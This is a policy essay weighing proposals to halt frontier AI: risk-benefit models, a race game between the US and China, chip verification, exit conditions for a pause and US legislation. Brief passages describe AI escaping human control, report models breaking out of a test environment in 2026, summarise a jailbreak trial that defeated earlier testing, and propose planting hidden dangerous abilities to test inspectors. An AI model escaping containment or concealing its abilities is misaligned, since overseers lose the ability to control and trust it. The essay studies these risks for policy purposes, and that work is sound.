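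Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but said that this is very different from not caring about extinction. He argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive stayed happy. He is right, and the difference matters because even a modest concern for future people raises the figure from eight months to 11 years.

Another commenter pointed out that failure could be worse than death. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model counts a failed launch as the loss of all remaining years of life, so it cannot represent outcomes worse than death. Including them would favour a longer wait if waiting made them less likely.

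### Risking extinction to get richer

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took a different approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI makes people richer instead of making them live longer. Society runs an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction, and chooses when to switch it off. It should keep the AI running as long as:

value of a year of life / a year's spending < growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

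Suppose an AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Running it for another year raises everyone's later spending by 10%, which is worth the risk if they value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly spending. Someone who spends $40,000 a year and values a year of life at $240,000, or six times her spending, should want the AI to run. As she gets richer, extra money matters less to her relative to staying alive. Once she values a year of life at more than ten times her yearly spending, she should want the AI to stop.

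How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

Economists disagree about which is closer to the truth, so the model cannot give one acceptable level of risk. But it suggests that greater wealth is a fairly weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction. As Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life don't lose their value to rich people as extra money does. In both models, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine.

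### Adding job losses

Neither model includes job losses. In Jones's model, everyone's spending rises with the economy. A displaced clerk who received none of the gains would face the 1% yearly risk with no benefit in return, so she should want the AI switched off at once. Sharing the gains would give her a reason to accept some risk.

In Bostrom's model, job losses would make life after a successful launch of superintelligence somewhat worse. If everyone lost a fifth of their quality of life for ten years, that would be equivalent to losing two good years. This loss would lengthen the best wait before launch by less than a day if people went on to live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the loss would add about eight months to the 11-year wait.

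Including job losses therefore supports a longer delay, but only slightly longer unless AI does little for health. The case for delay would be stronger if governments used the time to set up income support, because each year of waiting would then also reduce the harm to workers. Job losses during the wait support a shorter delay, because a clerk whom today's models have already replaced has less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain if it succeeds.

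Measures meant to protect workers can also delay superintelligence. Bostrom's examples are taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay people off. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases should count the delay as a drawback of these measures, while someone who expects it to escape human control should count the delay as a benefit.

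## Whether a restriction would hold if others went on

Several companies and at least two governments decide separately when to launch a superintelligence, so a halt by one leaves the others free to continue. Bostrom's calculations don't account for this because they treat humanity as a single decision-maker.

One objection to stopping alone is that the danger would remain, because a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped in San Francisco. Another is that whoever continued would gain the economic and military advantage that the others gave up. Amodei wrote in September that not building the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

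Some supporters of a halt accept much of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Catching up might take somewhat longer, because companies that are behind learn from those ahead, and a pause would give them less to learn from. In 2025, for example, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' answers.

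### The race as a game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. Pausing means taking every precaution and accepting slower progress, so a country that pauses may still build superintelligence first, and does so safely. If a racing country gets there first, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which is a disaster for both. Each country's payoff is:

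chance of winning safely + (1 − *W*) × chance that the rival wins safely − *C* × chance of disaster

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *C* is how bad a disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. The table applies the formula to two equally capable countries when *W* is 1.

| This country | Its rival | This country wins safely | Its rival wins safely | Disaster | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 3 | Payoff if *C* = 10 |
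|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 69% | 18% | 12% | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 18% | 69% | 12% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

These numbers illustrate both parts of the objection. If one of the two racing countries pauses, the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 12%, while the pausing country's chance of winning falls from 42.5% to 18%.

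Whether a country should pause anyway depends on *C*. If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

If a disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, each country does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing. An agreement to pause could then hold, provided each side could check what the other was doing. If a disaster is ten times as bad, pausing is slightly better even when the rival races.

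The formula also gives the values of *C* at which a country's best choice changes.

| Assumption | Keeps to a joint pause if *C* is at least | Pauses even if its rival races if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, racing carries a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| More doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |

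In this model, a smaller prize for the winner makes it easier both to keep a joint pause and to pause alone. A lower risk makes a joint pause harder to keep, because cheating is less dangerous. It makes pausing alone easier, because a country gains speed only by taking risks, so a less risky race is also slower.

A large gap between the countries creates a different problem. Suppose *C* is 2 and the United States would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The United States should then pause regardless of what China does, but China should race, because taking risks raises its chance of getting there first from 12% to 38%.

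Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited today and that competition still dominates. But they argue that those conditions may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, polls of Americans and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence doesn't show how Chinese leaders would weigh a disaster against winning, which matters because the choice in the model depends on what each government believes. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polls.

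President Trump's public statements suggest that the United States is playing the version of the game that ends in a race. His statement that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" implies a *W* close to 1. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he also blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, which implies a low *C*.

The model has each country choose only once. Real governments could watch each other and resume research if a rival cheated, which would make a pause much less risky to try, but only if they noticed the cheating in time.

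### Offers to slow down if others do

On December 6, 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should not pause unless China joined in. He put the chances of that at "very low" but said "we should try", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He believes a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei also wants the pause to be verifiable.

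Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would tighten security and export controls, which would hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. This would not need a treaty, but Chinese leaders would have to decide to slow down while export controls gave them reason to think the United States only wanted to stay ahead.

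Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that in September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. OpenAI's Pachocki wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, thought this would be "a challenge". Anthropic had also proposed that leading laboratories set up a way to slow or pause training together, according to Fudan University.

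A company that offers to pause only if its rivals do risks little when they are unlikely to agree, so the offer is weak evidence of what it would do. Its unilateral actions are better evidence. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is moving more than 100 employees to work on safety, alignment and monitoring. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor.

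These delays are much shorter than the American lead over China, so they show that a leader can slow down a little by itself, but not that it would stay stopped after a rival caught up.

### China's position

On December 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say whether it would. She called for timely measures to prevent a loss of control, and for talks at the United Nations and elsewhere on a global framework with broad support, according to Sina's *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？外交部回应* (2026).

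The next day, journalists asked Mao about reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies stay ahead of China. She said that countries should not "try every means to seek absolute advantage and technological monopoly", and that China would safeguard its right to development, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that her colleague Guo Jiakun had responded to the September calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

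China publicly accepts that people could lose control of AI, but suspects that the United States wants to preserve its lead. It has joined limited international commitments before. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and a year later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

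On jobs, China favours rapid adoption with some protection for workers. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 90% use of AI agents and similar products by 2030. It also directs officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job.

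杨 reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to secure an agreement on AI safety. The G20's members include both the United States and China.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes what a joint halt would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would sort new training runs by the number of operations they need:

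- Above 10^24 operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.

The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The draft would let existing models stay in use and exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

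The coalition would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would check sales records and electricity use, inspect sites and follow up tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would not be an immediate threat.

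Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They would need physical access at first, because a determined government could still fake the chips' own usage reports. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building the limits into chips, for example by making them work only with a valid licence, but concede that such hardware is not ready.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections at nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they were enemies. But AI data centres are easier to hide than missile silos, and some are on military bases that countries don't want their rivals to enter.

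The draft relies on export controls and sanctions against countries that openly break the rules and, if those fail, on unspecified ways to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead and sensitive information could leak. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### Why research is harder to check than training

Better algorithms would weaken both this limit on training and the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling each year to about a third of the previous year's amount, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, after three years the hidden cluster of 16 chips could do in four weeks what used to take two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation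 about sevenfold by itself.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating easier. This is one of the few proposals that would restrict AI research in the strict sense, and its supporters call it "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Such a ban would be hard to verify. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but testing a new idea may need very few. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

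Researchers have to test many ideas at a larger scale before they can rely on them. A secret team might therefore want to use a large data centre, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the team's training code. Such inspections would not catch a government with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden research. They include interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations, and AI systems that search a company's code but report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

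A ban could work even if some people broke it. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% the computation needed to reach a given AI capability would fall by about a tenth each year instead of two-thirds. A limit on chips would then stay effective much longer.

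This reasoning depends on human researchers being scarce. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, as Claude is beginning to do at Anthropic, a secret project needs only chips.

### The shrinking ability to impose limits

Governments that do not want a halt today may still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett argues that they are gradually losing that ability, and sorts the causes by how easily a government could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and it can rein in companies that have gained too much political influence. It would have difficulty collecting chips that have spread to thousands of small owners, and it could not make researchers forget a better algorithm.

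Creating a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. No developer could therefore prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters and how people used them.

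Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a catastrophic one. METR's evidence that AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic suggests frontier models may be near or past that point. If so, the 2025 draft agreement is already partly out of date, because it assumes existing models are safe to leave in use.

Because nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning alone could justify almost any precaution, but his recommendations are fairly cheap and none of them would stop AI development. Governments would track chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, fund research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. The United States and China would also exchange information about their data centres and models.

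His advice to keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries is harder to combine with diplomacy because it relies on export controls, which look to China like the monopoly that Mao criticised. The controls make an agreement easier to verify but may make China less willing to sign one.

Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they have a reason to present a halt as feasible and urgent. Their accounts of the obstacles are more credible because the obstacles count against the policy they want.

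### Protecting jobs without an international agreement

The race argument is much weaker for jobs. Losing control of an AI system anywhere could harm everyone, but a Chinese insurer that replaces its clerks does not put American clerks out of work unless it competes with their employers for customers.

A halt to American frontier AI would still leave American workers exposed to foreign AI. An insurer could download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, or send its claims to a contractor abroad that uses one. The export controls in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act might slow the development of such models but would not remove those that already exist.

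Rules on adoption apply wherever the software comes from. California can make an insurer report layoffs whether a Chinese or an American model caused them, and it needs no other country's agreement. Beijing likewise did not need American consent for its ruling on dismissals.

These rules work best when the work has to be done inside the country, as in a hospital or a port. They also suit insurance, because states license insurers and can set conditions on how they handle claims, even if a contractor abroad does the work. The rules protect programmers, translators and call-centre staff less well. If a country made it expensive to automate their jobs, customers could buy the same service from a foreign company that had automated them. The government could tax such imports, but inspectors who struggle to tell whether AI is replacing or assisting clerks at home would find it even harder abroad.

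Income support and wage insurance help people whether they lose their jobs to domestic or foreign AI. They are harder to pay for if the AI is foreign, because the country can't tax most of the profits. Sanders's proposed wealth fund could take half the stock of an American AI company, but not of a Chinese one. A country that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued could therefore lose some of the same jobs and have less money to compensate the workers.

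## When a restriction would end, and who would decide

A halt to AI development could end because it had achieved its purpose, or because a government no longer wanted to accept the disadvantages while its rivals kept developing AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for designing an agreement to make the first outcome more likely. He also notes that people who propose limits have paid little attention to how to lift them.

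### Four versions of "until"

The table compares the exit conditions of four proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two rows because it combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

| Proposal | What must be true first | How anyone would measure it | Who decides | If it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified | The prohibition stays |
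| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | No condition, because the ban is permanent | Not applicable | Congress, if it repeals the law | The ban stays |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the pause | A new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | Filled posts and published rules | Probably the department | The pause continues |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Laws "ensure" safety reviews, protection from displacement, shared wealth and harmless data centres, and one of them ends the moratorium | Congress's own judgement | Congress and the president | The moratorium continues |
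| Draft international agreement | Still open, but perhaps years of success in making AI pursue the goals people intend, and agreement that the methods work | Not settled | A council led by the United States and China | The limits stay, though a country may leave with 12 months' notice |

None of the four has an end date. The statement is a single sentence, so it has little room to say who would decide, but the longer documents are not much clearer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, would lift a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify whose confidence counts.

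Congress could end the moratorium without meeting the Moratorium Act's seemingly strict conditions, because it can repeal any law it has passed. The repeal would be valid even if it gave workers nothing. The conditions would work only as a public promise that members might be embarrassed to break. The wording in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would be even easier to satisfy. It asks for legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", and sponsors could describe almost any AI law that way.

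Presidents who dislike an agency can leave its posts empty, and the Federal Election Commission lacked enough members to vote for most of 2020. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, however, an empty Department of Artificial Intelligence would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted AI companies to resume training would have to build their regulator. That president could also staff it quickly with people from the industry, who could write clear but undemanding rules.

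### Asking for a result or an action

A restriction can be set to end when a result is achieved, such as safe AI or no job displacement, or when an action is taken, such as passing a law or opening an agency. Results are closer to what people want from a restriction, but they are much harder to establish. It is easy to check whether Congress has passed a law, but the law may not make AI safer or workers better off.

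No economy could meet a condition of "no displacement." Employers lay people off every month for many reasons, and nobody can reliably tell how often AI is the cause. A more realistic condition would be that most clerks who lose their jobs have at least 90% of their former income two years later, counting wage insurance. States could calculate the wage part of that income from records employers already file. The government would need at least two years to find out whether the condition was met, and could test it only on people who had already lost their jobs.

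Safety tests have a different weakness. A system can pass them and still be unsafe. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the first trial had been the condition for ending a halt, the halt would have ended too early.

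A reasonable compromise would be to require an agency to demonstrate its competence before the pause ends. For example, developers could secretly train a few small models to hide a dangerous ability, and the pause would end only when the agency's inspectors could identify them. This would require more of the agency than hiring staff and publishing rules, though it would not prove that future models were safe.

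### Making one halt wait for both concerns

The Moratorium Act would keep a single restriction in place until Congress had dealt with both safety and jobs. If safety took five years and worker protection took twelve, developers would remain restricted for seven years after the safety problem was solved.

Uncertainty about how long each problem will take makes the expected wait for both longer. Suppose each will independently take either two years or ten, with equal chances, for an average of six. A halt that waits for both would last two years only if both were resolved in two, which has a one-in-four chance, and ten years otherwise, so it would last eight years on average. Requiring both also raises the risk of a permanent halt. If each condition independently had a one-in-four chance of never being met, there would be a 44% chance that at least one never would be.

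Progress on only one of the two problems would not lift any restrictions, so there would be less incentive to make it. AI companies can pay for safety research, but only Congress can pass labour laws. A company that had solved its safety problems would still have to wait for Congress, and might have done better to spend the money on lobbying. Supporters of the Act could answer that the joint condition is meant to give rich companies a reason to lobby for laws that help workers such as clerks.

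The better argument for joining the two concerns is that more people would support the halt. Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, have found common cause against data centres. Scher and colleagues, who mainly fear losing control of AI, point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, so people who don't fear losing control may still support one. They suggest that world leaders could add unemployment to the conditions for lifting the halt.

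People who support a halt for different reasons may disagree about when to end it. Someone worried about human extinction would want the halt to continue even after Congress had passed a generous wage insurance law, while a union leader might not. Finke raises the same difficulty for treaties, because governments and their expert advisers may differ in how they weigh unemployment against rogue AI.

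One law could keep much of the coalition together by setting separate limits on AI training and adoption, so that neither has to last until both problems are resolved. The limit on training would loosen as safety evidence improved. The limit on adoption, which could be a tax, would shrink as displaced workers found jobs. Economic modeling of automation taxes supports phasing them out this way. Workers would lose some leverage, since companies could resume their largest projects before Congress had finished protecting workers. I think the tradeoff is worthwhile, because a ban on training does little for clerks whom existing AI models can already replace.

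### Fixed dates, renewal votes and gradual loosening

Finke compares several ways to end or relax an international limit on the computing power used to train AI. He grades each on accuracy (whether it tracks the real level of risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

| What would allow the limit to loosen or end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Precedent |
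|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Low |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but it is still significant that nothing scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. "Medium" also seems too high for an absence of incidents, because a year without incidents from weak models is poor evidence about strong ones and, as Finke warns, someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident on purpose.

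A fixed end date is easy to check but isn't tied to whether AI has become safer. Companies could also buy chips and save up new methods while they waited, then advance very quickly once the restriction ended.

If governments can't agree on whether to extend a restriction, it ends if it has an expiry date and continues if it doesn't. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to block renewal. Without an end date, its supporters would only have had to block a repeal. A halt that continues by default therefore suits people who think developers should bear the burden of proof, while one that expires suits people who fear a permanent ban.

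Finke recommends a five-year agreement that would limit AI from the start. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not accept the conditions by the end of the five years, they could agree to extend the limit for two more years or let it expire. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study damage to the ozone layer before they had agreed on cuts, though Finke would postpone only the decision about how to lift the limit.

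The plan is practical, but it favours resuming development, because a country that wanted to resume could block both the conditions and the extension. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. They prefer an open-ended halt that leaders can shorten, since nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. He chose four months because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But one departure could end the whole agreement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits on warships lapsed for every member two years later.

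Governments could instead raise the limit in steps and examine the new models before each increase. The size of the steps is hard to judge because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that computation falls by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then after five years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a model as capable as one that needs 2.4 × 10^26 today, even if nobody had voted to raise the limit. That is 24 times the level at which the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin.

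### Two scientific pauses that ended

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research and later resumed it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. It ended for most experiments in February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment.

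The participants had sealed laboratories and a plan to use bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but no proof that the work was safe. Much of the reassuring evidence came later. In experiments published in 1979, for example, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Regulators could then relax the rules in steps.

The other pause began in October 2014, after lapses involving anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox at federal laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and promised to lift the pause once it had a policy for deciding which studies to fund. Officials exempted some projects early on. After work by a federal advisory board and a commissioned study of risks and benefits, the health department adopted a review process in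 December 2017 and ended the pause.

This condition required the government to act, which it could do without settling whether the research was worth the risk. Critics complained that the reviewers worked in secret, and the argument continued. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Both pauses were easier to end than a halt to frontier AI would be. They covered a short list of experiments, and most of the affected US laboratories depended on government grants, so officials could attach safety rules to the money. AI companies mostly pay for their own research. Biologists also largely trusted their physical containment, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

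Neither pause required solving an economic problem before work could resume. If the Asilomar scientists had also had to guarantee that genetic engineering would put nobody out of work, they could not have resumed in 1975.

### What the public has agreed to

The 2025 statement makes strong public buy-in a condition for building superintelligence. In a poll its organisers published alongside it, 64% of Americans felt that superhuman AI should not be developed "until it is proven" safe and controllable, according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

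The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, summarises this as 64% agreement with the statement. That slightly overstates the result, because the poll question concerned proof, while the statement requires scientific consensus. The group that ran the poll also wanted a ban. Still, buy-in was plainly lacking, and wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 64% to 5%.

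In 2026, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area and that nearly half of Americans were strongly opposed, Giella reported. In a Politico poll the same year, about two in three respondents said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

Neither result measures support for a national halt. People often oppose large buildings near their homes even though they use what those buildings provide. Someone who sees a moderate risk from AI may still prefer stricter testing to a ban, or think China would build it anyway.

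Votes are better evidence of commitment than polls, because they have consequences. In November voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message". The results show clear support for restricting data centres, at least in the places that voted, but the measures were not about whether OpenAI should stop training models. A voter worried about her electricity bill could support one while using a chatbot every day.

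None of this shows who is right about the danger. Most voters have no way to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, and even specialists disagree widely about it. Polls also can't establish whether AI caused the fall in hiring of young office workers. Public opinion carries more weight on whether a risk is acceptable, because the public would bear it. To learn what people would accept, pollsters should ask about the trade-offs, including how long a halt should last, whether it should continue if China kept doing the research, and whether it should stay in place until jobs were protected, even if experts were already satisfied about safety.

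It is also unclear how anyone would establish "strong" buy-in. A government could hold a referendum, but a national vote would leave out everyone abroad, who would face the same danger from a superintelligence that escaped. Opinion may shift quickly after an accident or a medical breakthrough. A sensible rule would require support to last for a year or two, so that a brief rise in support could not end a ban.

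### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January they will choose which bills get a vote. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress, Gioino reported. The Data Center Moratorium Act went to the same committee in March, according to the Senate's text of the bill. Both bills lapse in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them for Congress to consider them again.

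Sanders will chair the committee on health, education and labour. He can hold hearings on AI and jobs there, but if the new bills go to the Commerce Committee again, he won't control what happens to them. His party is also divided over how far to go, and the construction unions that oppose a halt have influence with many Democrats.

Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement may have a better chance of passing, since he hopes for Republican votes. In an interview cited by Reason, he said the bill is meant to stop AI from improving itself unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". If that became the legal test, it would be vaguer than any condition in the two Acts. Several lawmakers have also proposed requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms. This requirement would not stop development, so it would not need a condition for ending.

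Any national halt would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. His term runs until January 2029, so state limits on data centres are more likely until then. A future president who signed a halt with no end date could veto a bill to lift it. Congress would then need the same two-thirds vote to end the halt, even if majorities in both chambers thought its conditions had been met.
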